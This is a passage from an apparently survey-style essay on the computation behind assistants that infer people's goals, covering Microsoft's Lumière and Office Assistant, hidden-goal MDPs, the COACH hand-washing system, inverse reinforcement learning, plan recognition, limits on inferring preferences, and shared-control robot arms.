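This takes almost no computation, but the experts set the rate in advance. If the user finishes the chart at once and starts on something else, the program still counts the old evidence as a sign of work on charts for a while. If the user is still stuck after 17 actions, the program has discounted evidence that was still relevant. A model that explicitly represented changes of goal could use the later actions to tell these cases apart.

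The group also tried to reduce computation by running the analysis at regular intervals, only after certain events, or only when the computer was idle. They considered using a quick calculation to decide whether a slower one was worth starting.

### Instrumenting Excel and asking the experts

The program could not infer anything without data on the user's actions, which Excel did not provide. The Excel developers built a special version that recorded some mouse and keyboard actions, the opening and closing of menus and dialog boxes, and the selection of cells, charts and other objects. Even then, Horvitz and colleagues could not get every event they wanted, so they had to redefine some of the model's variables to fit the events they had.

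A single click means little, so the group wrote the Lumière Events Language, in which a designer could define meaningful patterns of low-level events. Seq detected events that happened in a given order, and TightSeq did the same but allowed nothing in between. Rate counted how often something happened in a period, and Dwell detected that the user had done nothing for a given time. With these, a designer could define "selected a chart, then paused for 10 seconds" as one observation, or define an event the group called "menu surfing". The language could also scale time to match how fast a particular person worked. A translator turned the definitions into C++ code.

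All this work came before any inference, which supports Zhi-Xuan's point about missing software. Later modelling languages could have saved some of the programming, but not the negotiation over which events Excel would report.

Assigning the probabilities took further work. Heckerman and Horvitz give figures for the Answer Wizard, the larger system that Microsoft built from the question-answering half of the prototype and shipped in Office 95. The model for Word alone had over 1,000 help topics, 5,000 terms and 145,000 links between them. Experts gave each link a probability on a scale of 1 to 13, where each step multiplied the probability by the same factor. The links covered about 3% of the possible topic-term pairs, and the program gave every other pair the same small default probability. A full-time expert completed about 40 topics a week, so Word took about 25 weeks of one person's work.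 Translating a model into another language took about a month, and Microsoft did this for twelve languages.

Heckerman and Horvitz conclude that better search usually doesn't justify this much handwork, but that it can in a product with many millions of users. The developers required a good answer among the first five suggestions for at least 99% of the test questions they had collected from online forums, email and laboratory studies. In studies with users, who could rephrase a question up to three times, the figure was about 75%. The experts had modelled how people ask for help in sentences, and many of the failures came from people who typed a single vague word instead of describing what they wanted.

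No such figures exist in the 1998 paper for the other half of the prototype, which inferred goals from actions.

### Deciding when to interrupt

The prototype estimated both what help the user needed and the probability that they wanted it at that moment. When that probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared. In one demonstration, the user searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. The window then offered help with formatting cells, checking spelling and performing calculations.

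Users set the threshold themselves with a slider in the window. Horvitz's web page about the work, *Lumiere Project*, describes this "volume control", which ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The window did not interrupt typing, and if the user ignored it, it disappeared with a short apology. The program did not offer help again until its most likely topics had changed.

The slider stands in for the threshold calculation that Horvitz published in 1999 with LookOut. Anyone can move it after an unwanted interruption, without having to assign numbers to the value of timely help and the harm of interrupting, which few people could do.

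The system could also have reduced its uncertainty by asking the user directly. The group experimented early on with approximate calculations of the value of information, but the Excel prototype only monitored the user's actions and waited for questions.

### What reached Office 97

Microsoft first showed the prototype to the division that makes Office, its suite of business programs, in January 1994. Three years later, Office 97 included the Office Assistant, a cartoon character (by default a paperclip called Clippit, soon known as Clippy) that answered questions and offered tips. Horvitz and colleagues list what had changed on the way:

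| | Excel prototype | Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | About 40 | Up to thousands in each program |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of events over time | A few simple actions, and only the most recent |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
| User profile and competence | Included | Left out |
| Decision to interrupt | Estimated probability against the user's threshold | Simple rules |

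The product's models covered far more goals, with far less evidence about each. They did consider the document's contents and what the user was looking at, as well as the user's recent actions. In Microsoft's blog post *More about learning from the past*, Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, gives the example of a user who chose Print, cancelled, chose Print again and then clicked on the Assistant, which should then suggest help with printing.

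This Bayesian analysis ran only when the user asked for help. According to Horvitz, the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules that brought the character forward with unrequested tips. When the researchers heard of the plan, they worried that it would distract people. In Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* in May 1997, Horvitz described the periodic tips as essentially random and called the Assistant a first pass, "quite limited" compared with the research. Users quoted in the same article called the Assistant obnoxious and pesky, while Sinofsky said most feedback had been very positive.

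The best-known rule was in Word. When someone started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the Assistant displayed a message saying that they seemed to be writing a letter and offering help. The guess was usually right, but most of these people could manage the letter themselves, and without a user profile the product had no lasting record of who could. In his memoir *Hardcore Software*, Sinofsky calls this tip the team's real mistake. Accepting the offer made matters worse, because it opened a complicated series of options that most people did not use.

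### Computation and product decisions

The clearest case of computation forcing a compromise came before the product existed, when the researchers gave up full temporal networks. Limited computation may also explain the product's short queue of events. In the patent, Horvitz and colleagues suggest keeping only the last few events as one way to simplify the treatment of time, and Office 97 did something similar. But their 1998 paper doesn't explain why the queue was short, or why the product left out the profile and the reasoning about competence. Sinofsky recalls severe limits on disk space and memory, but in connection with the character's animations.

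The character and the rules for interrupting were product decisions. Comparing a probability with a threshold takes negligible computation, and the prototype had already demonstrated it. Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), an account by a Microsoft insider, suggests that the Office team's choice of which tasks the Assistant offered to help with may have contributed to its mixed reception.

In *Hardcore Software*, Sinofsky writes that the hardest part was knowing when the Assistant should step in, and that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. He disagrees with Horvitz, who told *The Economist* that the problem was that Office had not used enough of the technology. The remark hurt Sinofsky, who regarded the Assistant as the researchers' work as much as his own team's.

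Sinofsky's argument has some force, because a method that works for 40 problems in Excel may fail for thousands across Office, and human experts had struggled even when limited to Excel. But Office 97 did not use the Bayesian estimate to decide when to interrupt, so complaints about its interruptions are not evidence against the estimate. Neither man cites a trial that compared the two methods on the same users.

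## Folder prediction and hand-washing prompts as hidden-goal decision problems

The Lumière prototype inferred what a user needed but did not plan ahead. In the 2000s, two research groups built assistants that did, by treating assistance as a POMDP in which the user's state is hidden. One, from Oregon State University, predicted which folder a computer user was trying to reach. The other, from Toronto, prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands.

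### A fixed policy and an unknown goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which expands a 2007 conference paper, defines the hidden-goal MDP, a POMDP in which the assistant can see everything except the person's goal. The person picks a goal from a finite list at the start and keeps it. Person and assistant then take turns, and the assistant may choose to do nothing. The person follows a fixed policy, π(a | s, g), which is the human model and need not be optimal. The assistant tries to maximise the total reward from both sides' actions, as the person would value it.

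If the assistant knew the goal, it would have an ordinary MDP to solve, in which the person's next action is part of the outcome of the assistant's action. With 226 possible goals, it faces one of 226 such MDPs without knowing which. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the person as oblivious to the assistant, which leaves out anyone who waits for help or deliberately makes the goal obvious.

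The PSPACE-completeness result mentioned earlier, which Fern and Tadepalli proved in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), holds even if every action's effect is deterministic. Deterministic effects make ordinary POMDPs easier, but in a hidden-goal MDP the person can still act at random. The proof uses a version of the hidden-clause game in which the clause is the person's goal and the person makes the coin tosses. Fern and Tadepalli call such cases "pathological" because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, whereas real people usually reveal their goals much sooner.

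### A guarantee for short-sighted help

Fern and Tadepalli therefore looked for a restricted class of problems in which simple methods work well. In a helper action MDP, the assistant guesses the person's next move and prepares it, for example by opening a door. If the move suits the goal, the person accepts the help and the assistant scores a point. Otherwise the person carries on and loses nothing. The person takes only actions that suit the goal.

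Finding the best strategy remains PSPACE-complete, but a rule that considers only the next move does nearly as well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far. For each possible guess, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals that the guess would suit, then makes the guess with the largest total.

The guarantee holds because every wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose a cook may be making any of eight dishes, all equally likely, and the assistant guesses that the cook will fetch eggs first:

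- If eggs suit five of the dishes and the cook fetches flour instead, all five are ruled out, because the cook would have accepted the eggs for any of them. At most three dishes remain.
- If eggs suit only three dishes, they were still the best guess, so flour suits three at most. The cook's dish must be one of those.

After n wrong guesses, the remaining goals have a total prior probability of at most ½ⁿ. The true goal g is always among them, so its own prior probability cannot be larger than that. This limits the number of wrong guesses:

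n ≤ log₂(1 / P(g))

With eight equally likely dishes, the assistant makes at most three mistakes, however long the recipe is. The average of this limit over all goals is the entropy of the prior, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the prior is unknown, the assistant can treat all goals as equally likely, and its number of mistakes will then never exceed log₂ of the number of goals.

In general, looking further ahead could not improve on this by much. Fern and Tadepalli describe a task in which the person goes left or right at a series of forks, and each goal lies at the end of a different route. Every guess has an even chance of being wrong, so with eight goals and three forks any assistant makes 1.5 mistakes on average. If only one action suits each goal in each situation, the short-sighted rule is exactly optimal, because the person will do the same thing whatever the assistant guesses,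 and the assistant cannot learn more by guessing differently.

If the million possible meals in the earlier example were all equally likely, the limit would be 20 mistakes. That is a strong limit for a task with hundreds of steps, but it guarantees nothing if the person only has to fetch 20 items. Using the rule also requires knowing which actions suit each goal, which means solving the person's planning problem for every goal.

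The assistant's assumption about a person's competence also matters. If it assumes that people never make mistakes, a single mistake can permanently rule out the true goal. If it assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, every action is possible under every goal, so no goal is ever ruled out.

Fern and Tadepalli say the class fits many real programs, from auto-complete to "Microsoft's infamous Paperclip". Auto-complete is a good example, since people can easily type past a wrong suggestion. But the Lumière sessions had shown that bad advice distracts people from their work, which makes the Paperclip a poor example.

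### Acting as if the goal will soon be known

For hidden-goal MDPs in general, Fern and colleagues have no such guarantee. Their practical assistant keeps a full belief over goals, starting from a Boltzmann-rational human model, and can adjust that model to the individual as it watches. It then scores each action with the QMDP approximation:

score(a) = sum over g of b(g) × Q(s, a, g)

Here Q(s, a, g) is the value of the action if the assistant knew the goal was g and could help perfectly from then on. The formula assumes all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so the assistant solves one MDP for each goal and never has to plan over beliefs.

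The drawback is that QMDP assigns no value to gathering information. In the kitchen example, where asking was worth 0.8 and acting at once 0.276, a QMDP assistant would wait. It would value waiting at 1 because QMDP assumes that the person's choice of drink will be known by the next step. Fern and colleagues expected this to do little harm where people's actions soon reveal their goals, and they left questions out of their experiments.

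They also tried a version that needed less computation, called a rollout, which estimates an action's value by simulating the person finishing the task alone after the assistant has helped once. In a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, twelve computer science students needed 64% fewer actions with the rollout version than the task would have taken without help, and 54% fewer with the QMDP version. The rollout version probably did better because it evaluated each action as if the assistant had only one chance to help, while the QMDP version tended to delay helping until the recipe was nearly certain.

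In a second game, the assistant opened doors for a player crossing a grid. The rollout version saved the students 55% of their actions, compared with 25% for opening doors at random and 78% for an assistant that knew the goal. Fern and colleagues then added a search through possible future beliefs, and tested it on simulated players that imitated the students:

| Look-ahead | Doors: actions saved | Doors: time per action | Kitchen: actions saved | Kitchen: time per action |
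|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0.03 s | 63.8% | 0.01 s |
| 2 steps | 59.7% | 0.35 s | 64.6% | 0.19 s |
| 3 steps | 62.3% | 2.61 s | 64.5% | 1.00 s |

Three steps of look-ahead took about 80 times as long in both games. It saved a further eight percentage points of the actions in the game with doors and almost nothing in the kitchen game. The eight-point gain may overstate the benefit, because the search used the same model of behaviour that controlled the simulated players.

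### Predicting folders

The third test used records of real work on a computer. Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, in *Fewer Clicks and Less Frustration* (2006), had already built a program that predicted which folder someone wanted when opening or saving a file. It took the user straight to the most likely folder, so they needed no clicks if the prediction was right, and offered two more folders one click away. It made its predictions once per request, and chose only from folders the person had used before and the folders that contained them.

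Fern and colleagues turned this into a hidden-goal MDP in which the goal is the destination folder. Their assistant made new recommendations after every click, because a click away from the suggested folders is evidence about where the user is going. It also considered all 226 folders, by mixing the old program's probabilities with an equal share for every folder. To choose its recommendations it used rollouts. They replayed 810 recorded requests and measured the average number of clicks per request:

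| | One prediction | New predictions after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Folders used before | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The two changes together saved more than the sum of what each saved alone, probably because the assistant can seldom guess an unfamiliar folder on the first try but can narrow it down as the user clicks towards it.

The full assistant needed 10% fewer clicks than the original program, or about 112 fewer over the 810 requests. The standard Windows dialog box needed 2.6 clicks per request, so the original program accounts for nine-tenths of the total saving. Bao and Dietterich likewise report in *FolderPredictor* that their predictor alone halved the number of clicks. The decision model added only a small saving, though it did so with a general method not designed for folders.

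The test paired the new assistant with a simulated user that took every helpful shortcut and otherwise followed the best route, so the figures do not account for real people overlooking a good suggestion or wasting time reading a bad one. The guarantee for short-sighted help does not explain the result, because with 226 equally likely folders it allows seven mistakes, more than the number of clicks in a typical search.

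### COACH and the 42-hour computation

COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home) tracked a person's hands through a camera above a sink. It could do nothing, play a prompt or call a human caregiver. Prompts ranged from a brief spoken instruction to a video demonstration. The goal was known to be hand-washing, but the person's progress and how they would respond to help were hidden.

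In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005), Boger, Poupart and colleagues solved the hand-washing problem with and without hidden information, which shows how much computation the hidden information added. When nothing was hidden, the model had 25,090,560 states, and they solved it exactly in 64 minutes using a method that groups together states with the same value. They then added one hidden trait, whether the person's responsiveness to prompts was high or low, and assumed that the sensors were right only 75% of the time. This doubled the number of states and made the problem far too hard to solve exactly. Computing an approximate policy took 42.7 hours.

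In simulation, that policy earned an average reward of 100.1. The policy from the fully visible model earned 95.6 when the program treated the most likely state as if it were certain. With full knowledge of the state, the average reward would have been 134.2.

Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, describe the version that people with dementia used:

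| | 2005 model | Model tested with users |
|---|---|---|
| States | 50,181,120 | 207,360 |
| Actions | 20 | 25 |
| Possible observations | 12 | 198 |
| Hidden traits of the person | Responsiveness | Responsiveness, awareness, level of dementia |
| Time to compute the policy | 42.7 hours | 42 hours |

The later model had far fewer states because it dropped most of the counters for past prompts and delays, but it took just as long to solve. Fern and colleagues wrote in 2014 that COACH, with 1,280 states, was small enough to solve exactly, but neither the earlier nor the later model was small enough for that.

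Both models used a point-based method, which plans for a sample of beliefs rather than every possible one. The hand-washing program gets its sample by simulating many hand-washings and collecting the beliefs that come up. It then works backwards to find good plans for those beliefs, and records what each plan is worth in every state. The version tested with users kept 150 plans. When the system is running, it averages each plan's values over its current belief and takes the first action of the plan that scores highest. Even without shortcuts, this takes only about 31 million multiplications, so a laptop could do it while someone was washing their hands.

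The camera software ran at 10 to 20 frames per second, much faster than anyone can follow a prompt. Hoey and colleagues could have represented the timing explicitly in the POMDP, but they judged the extra computation unacceptable. Instead, they used a simple rule that updated the belief when the hands moved in a way that would change it significantly, or when nothing had happened for a long time.

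### Results at the sink

In *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (2008), Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues report a trial with six residents of a Toronto care home. Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, with a caregiver's help and with COACH in alternating two-week periods. With COACH, the five residents with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without the caregiver, compared with 4.4 when they didn't have it. The caregiver's interventions fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per washing. Two of the five residents accounted for over nine-tenths of that fall, as two others already needed almost no help and the fifth hardly changed. The sixth resident, who had severe dementia, completed more steps with COACH but needed the caregiver just as often.

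The prompts seem to explain only part of the improvement. Over the whole trial, the five residents completed up to about 50 more steps without the caregiver, but they completed a step after a correct prompt only 25 times. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH may have helped by allowing longer pauses than most caregivers would, because residents sometimes resumed after them. The caregiver also left the room during the COACH periods, so she had fewer chances to step in early.

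COACH gave 147 correct prompts and 152 mistaken ones. Of the mistaken prompts, 107 told people to use the soap, and 59 of those came after they had finished washing. The designers had let COACH's belief drift from "finished" back towards "not washed" so that the system could recover if it had wrongly concluded that the task was over. If someone dried their hands slowly, the belief drifted far enough to set off a prompt. This was a fault in the model that more computation would not have corrected.

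It is also unclear how much the 42 hours of planning contributed. In Hoey and colleagues' simulations, the computed policy earned an average reward of 4.8, while hand-written thresholds applied to the same belief earned 4.6, and the difference was not significant. The trial did not compare the policy with the thresholds. An earlier COACH with hand-coded rules had increased the number of steps people completed alone by about 25%, but Mihailidis and colleagues consider the trials too different to compare.

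Computing COACH's policy in advance also fixed its model of the human. COACH could estimate how responsive a person was in general, but it could not learn that one resident ignored its requests to use soap, often telling it "No thank you, I don't want to", yet obeyed the same request from a human. The Oregon State assistant, which chose each action as it went along, could revise its model of a player after every round of the game with doors. Hoey and colleagues had begun work on a version of COACH that would learn individual habits, but found that such learning came with "a high complexity cost".

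## Inferring goals by solving a planning problem for each one

The Oregon State assistant predicted a person's behaviour by working out how good each action would be under each goal. Between 2007 and 2010, researchers in Illinois, Massachusetts and Barcelona developed this idea into general methods for inferring people's goals from their actions. This is the first half of an assistant's job, but none of them built a whole assistant. The methods differ in which step takes the most computing time.

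### Sampling reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding the reward function that explains someone's behaviour. Early methods returned a single answer, although many reward functions usually fit. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every reward function R a probability instead:

P(R | observed actions) ∝ P(R) × [product over observed (s, a) of P(a | s, R)]

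The last term is the Boltzmann human model, with the reward function in place of the goal. A reward function here assigns a number to every state, so a world with 1,000 states has 1,000 adjustable numbers, and no program can try every combination. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its probability. At every step, the program changes the rewards slightly, compares the probability of the new function with that of the old one, and then keeps the old one or switches to the new one. Its estimate is the average of the functions it visits.

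Each comparison requires solving an MDP to find the value of the observed actions under the new rewards. Ramachandran and Amir call this "an expensive operation", and their algorithm, PolicyWalk, avoids starting from scratch each time by keeping the best policy for the current rewards. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the program can quickly compute the old policy's value under the new ones and check whether any other action is now better. If so, a few rounds of improvement to the old policy are usually enough to find the new best one.

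Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a uniform prior, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of states. For 1,000 states this is about a million steps, ignoring constant factors. Each step checks every action in every state, so with four actions per state the program checks about four billion values. The proof also requires the rewards to shrink as the number of states grows. Unless the noise parameter rises to compensate, smaller rewards make the assumed person behave more randomly, so the guarantee applies only when the actions are weak evidence. Ramachandran and Amir nevertheless consider the requirement harmless, since a program can scale the rewards up again afterwards.

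Another of their results is more useful to an assistant. If the assistant must commit to a policy now and will learn nothing more, its best choice is the optimal policy for the *average* reward function. It then has to solve only one MDP, however many reward functions are possible. The kitchen assistant did this on a small scale when it averaged +1 and −1 to get 0.276. The shortcut does not cover asking a question, because an assistant asks in order to learn more.

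Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on two simulated experts in random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. One expert had stopped learning shortly before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither was exactly Boltzmann-rational, but the method recovered their rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

### Comparing the inferences with people's

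In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people infer goals this way. Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move around a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. The maze contained three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap. In the first experiment, the researchers paused each clip partway and asked 16 people how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four of an alien's past journeys and rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

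Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that uses only the dot's latest move. The table shows how well each correlates with people's average ratings.

| | Goal now | Goal earlier | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
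| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model, and a few clips account for the difference. In these clips the dot went around the wall although the wall had a gap, and its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The simple rule gave the two goals about equal ratings. To match people's judgment, a program has to work out the route the dot would have taken towards B, so it needs a plan for each goal.

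Planning mattered more in the third experiment. The simple rule and the model with changing goals treated a detour as a change of mind, so they gave no basis for predicting that the alien would repeat it. The subgoal model could infer that the alien meant to pass through a particular square, and predicted that it would also do so from the new starting point.

The high correlations come from models whose parameters Baker and colleagues fitted to the ratings, although they checked the fit on held-out data. No single version fitted best in all three experiments. More importantly for an assistant, the researchers drew the paths themselves, so the experiments could not test whether the program infers a real person's goal correctly. The results are good evidence that *observers* reason by inverse planning, but much weaker evidence that people act as the human model assumes. Baker and colleagues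 allow that our mental models of other people may be simpler than the people themselves.

Baker and colleagues' method computes a full policy for every goal, with a value for each action in each state. The maze has at most 153 open squares and the dot has nine actions, so one round of value iteration updates at most 1,377 values per goal. Allowing a subgoal in any square raises the number of policies from three to about 150, which is still manageable. But in the kitchen with 50 movable objects, storing the values of one action under one goal would take about 9 petabytes. They also assumed that the dot could see the whole maze. Modeling a dot with mistaken beliefs would require solving a POMDP for each goal instead of an MDP, and they left that for later work.

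### Two calls to a planner

A classical planner takes a compact description of a problem in which each action has only one possible outcome, and searches for one sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. It doesn't need a value for every state. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used such planners to infer goals. They kept a goal as a candidate only if one of the lowest-cost plans for it included the observed actions in the right order, possibly with unseen actions in between. To check this, they added a marker to the problem for each observed action, which became true when that action happened after all the earlier observed ones. They then added the markers to the goal, and if that raised the cost of the lowest-cost plan, they ruled out the original goal.

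Under this test, a single wasted step can eliminate every goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, therefore replaced it with a probability. For each goal G they call the planner twice, once for the cheapest plan that includes the observations O and once for the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost gives the probability of the observations:

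Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Suppose a shop is 10 steps away through a gap in a wall and 13 steps away around the end of the wall, and an observer sees someone go through the gap. For the shop, Δ is −3, and with β = 1 the probability of this observation is 0.953. For a café that is equally far by either route, Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5. If the two destinations were equally likely beforehand, the shop now has a probability of 0.656. If the person had gone around the end of the wall, Δ for the shop would have been +3, the probability of the observation would have been 0.047, and the café would now have a probability of 0.913.

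The formula considers only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. If four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and only one of them fits the observations, the formula gives a probability of 0.5, whereas counting the plans would give 0.25. Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and there are few ties.

They tested the method with an optimal planner, which always finds the best possible plan, and with a fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds. The program was given half of the actions in a plan and had to identify the goal. The percentages measure how often the true goal was among those it rated most likely.

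| Task | Possible goals | Optimal planner | Fast planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks to spell a word | 20 | 1,423 s, 100% | 53 s, 54% |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 814 s, 100% | 5.4 s, 100% |
| Attacking computer servers | 15 | 104 s, 100% | 4.4 s, 100% |
| Preparing a meal | 3 | 219 s, 100% | 0.7 s, 100% |

The fast planner lost accuracy only on the blocks. A plan that is longer than necessary distorts the difference in plan length. The 20 words also share letters, so their plans have many actions in common.

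An even faster approximation in the 2009 paper builds a simplified plan for each goal without any search and keeps the goals whose plans account for the most observed actions. On a similar set of block problems, it took 0.35 seconds, compared with 1,288 seconds for the exact method, and the two methods' lists of goals overlapped by 84%. But it doesn't produce probabilities, so an assistant could not use it to weigh helping against asking.

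### Too much work before the first action

An assistant has to infer a person's goal online, while the person is still acting. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier methods are poorly suited to this because they require computing an optimal plan or policy for every goal, often in advance.

Baker and colleagues' method does nearly all its computation before the person's first move. Once the program has a policy for each goal, it can update its belief about the person's goal by looking up a few numbers. But if someone moves the wall, every policy may be out of date, and the program has to recompute them, even for goals the person has probably never considered. PolicyWalk can start only once there are actions to explain, and each further action changes the probabilities that guide its sampling, so it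 has to keep sampling.

Ramírez and Geffner's method can start from any situation, but it must compute two new plans per goal whenever the observations change. The fast planner would take nearly ten minutes in total to repeat the calculation after each of the 11 actions in a typical plan for the block task. For the meal made from any subset of 20 items, each update would take 2.1 million planner calls, or 58 hours at a tenth of a second per call. Even the approximation without search would take about five hours if its time per goal stayed the same.

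Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that plan recognition fails when the person makes a mistake they cannot undo. Suppose a player wants a gem behind a locked door but uses their only key on a different door. No plan that includes this action can reach the gem, so the method gives the true goal a probability of zero, just when the player most needs help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which models a person who plans only a little way ahead.

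### What behaviour cannot settle

Faster planning would not show that the human model is right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proved the result behind the tea drinker with β = −1. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Even if the observer knew what the person would do in every situation, every reward function would fit that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

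Someone who always makes tea could be any of these people:

| What the person wants | How they choose | How to help |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Take the best action | Fetch the tea leaves |
| To avoid tea | Take the worst action | Hide the tea leaves |
| Nothing | Follow a fixed routine | Do nothing |
| To make exactly these movements | Take whatever is best right now | Keep out of the way |

The choice between theories that make the same predictions matters for an assistant, because it acts on what the person wants, and the four rows call for different help. In science, such theories are equally useful for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the two researchers, makes this point with a rival to general relativity that no experiment could distinguish from it.

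Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the person's goal. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to work out the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The fixed routine is little more than this description, so it is one of the shortest explanations. The explanation that the person wants to avoid tea is almost as simple as the explanation that they want it, because a program only has to reverse two signs to turn one into the other.

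Mindermann and Armstrong prove these steps, assuming a reasonable choice of programming language. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the routine, because the explanation has to record how strong each human bias is. It has to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The three methods above avoid this problem by assuming a planner, so the proof does not refute them. A designer who lists only tea and coffee as goals and assumes β is positive has supplied the missing information, and only the first row of the table is left. Mindermann and Armstrong call such additions normative assumptions and describe their result as "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions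 that a designer could try to write down.

An assistant that asks people about their goals still has to assume that they usually answer truthfully and know what they want, because an answer is also behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong note that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as slight as the order of the questions.

In practice, it is hard to decide how much to assume. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random and independent of one another, so a habit can make its inferences badly wrong. Suppose someone has tea every morning but always takes down the coffee grinder first, because it stands in front of the kettle. With the figures from the kitchen example, after three mornings the assistant would assign a 98.7% probability to this person wanting coffee.

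In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that a program could learn people's biases together with their preferences. In their 2024 critique of preference-based alignment, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest limiting the possible biases by assuming resource rationality, which means that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, so their mistakes come from shortcuts worth taking. Mindermann and Armstrong had considered a similar idea, which they thought might work in theory but expected to be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

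### Acting for reasons

Resource rationality would change the planner but keep the reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is to the reward function. They argue that people form their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic facts about a person. In forming them, people often use what philosophers call thick evaluative concepts, such as "rude" or "generous", which describe an action and judge it at the same time.

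For example, a host who prefers coffee may make tea because a guest asked for it. An inverse planner that considers two possible goals would correctly infer that the host is making tea. If it stored that goal as a preference, it would offer the host tea the next morning, after the guest had left.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several things a program could model instead:

- **Evaluative concepts.** The program would learn what people mean by words like "rude" and use these concepts as inputs to its model of how they decide.
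- **Patterns over time.** A reward for the current state cannot express "not the same drink two days running". Formal languages for sequences of events can. Adding yesterday's drink to the state would also work, but with two drinks it doubles the number of states.
- **Values that people do not trade off.** Someone torn between a friend's wedding and a parent's illness may have no exchange rate between the two. A single utility forces one on them. A program could keep a separate score for each value, or a range instead of a number, and model how people weigh their values when they have to choose.

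These are directions for research, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not test them against the Boltzmann model on the same behaviour. Most would also make each planning problem larger, and planning already takes most of the computation. Resource rationality may be an exception. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many of the decisions people face are intractable to solve optimally, so people can't be solving them that way. A program that imitates someone's limited planning may have less to compute than one that finds the optimal plan.

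*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes developers for fine-tuning language models as if everyone had the same preferences and never changed them. But in a talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2026), Zhi-Xuan still recommended AI agents that infer people's goals and constraints, and asked for "thicker accounts of human values and rationality" in the design of institutions such as automated negotiation. The 2024 critique also accepts learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale, such as finding a folder or making a drink when there are no guests.

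## Robot arms and self-driving vehicles that estimate intent in real time

Ramírez and Geffner's fast planner took 53 seconds to rank 20 possible goals. Someone steering a robot arm would notice a delay of a fraction of a second, and a vehicle that decides a second late may hit a pedestrian. Researchers building these systems in the 2010s kept an explicit probability distribution over people's goals and simplified the planning until it ran fast enough.

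### Helping before the goal is certain

People with little use of their arms can steer a robotic arm, but the work is slow. The robot's hand can move along three axes and rotate about each of them, while a typical joystick controls only two of these six motions at a time. In shared control, the robot adds its own movements to the user's. Most earlier systems predicted which object the user wanted and began to help only when confidence in the prediction was high. On a cluttered table, that may not happen until the hand has almost reached the object.

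*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treats the task as a POMDP in which only the user's goal is hidden. Because positions and movements are continuous, the researchers could not solve it exactly. They used the QMDP approximation, which they also call hindsight optimisation, as the Oregon State assistant did. The robot chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost given its belief about the user's goal, as if it would know the goal from the next step on.

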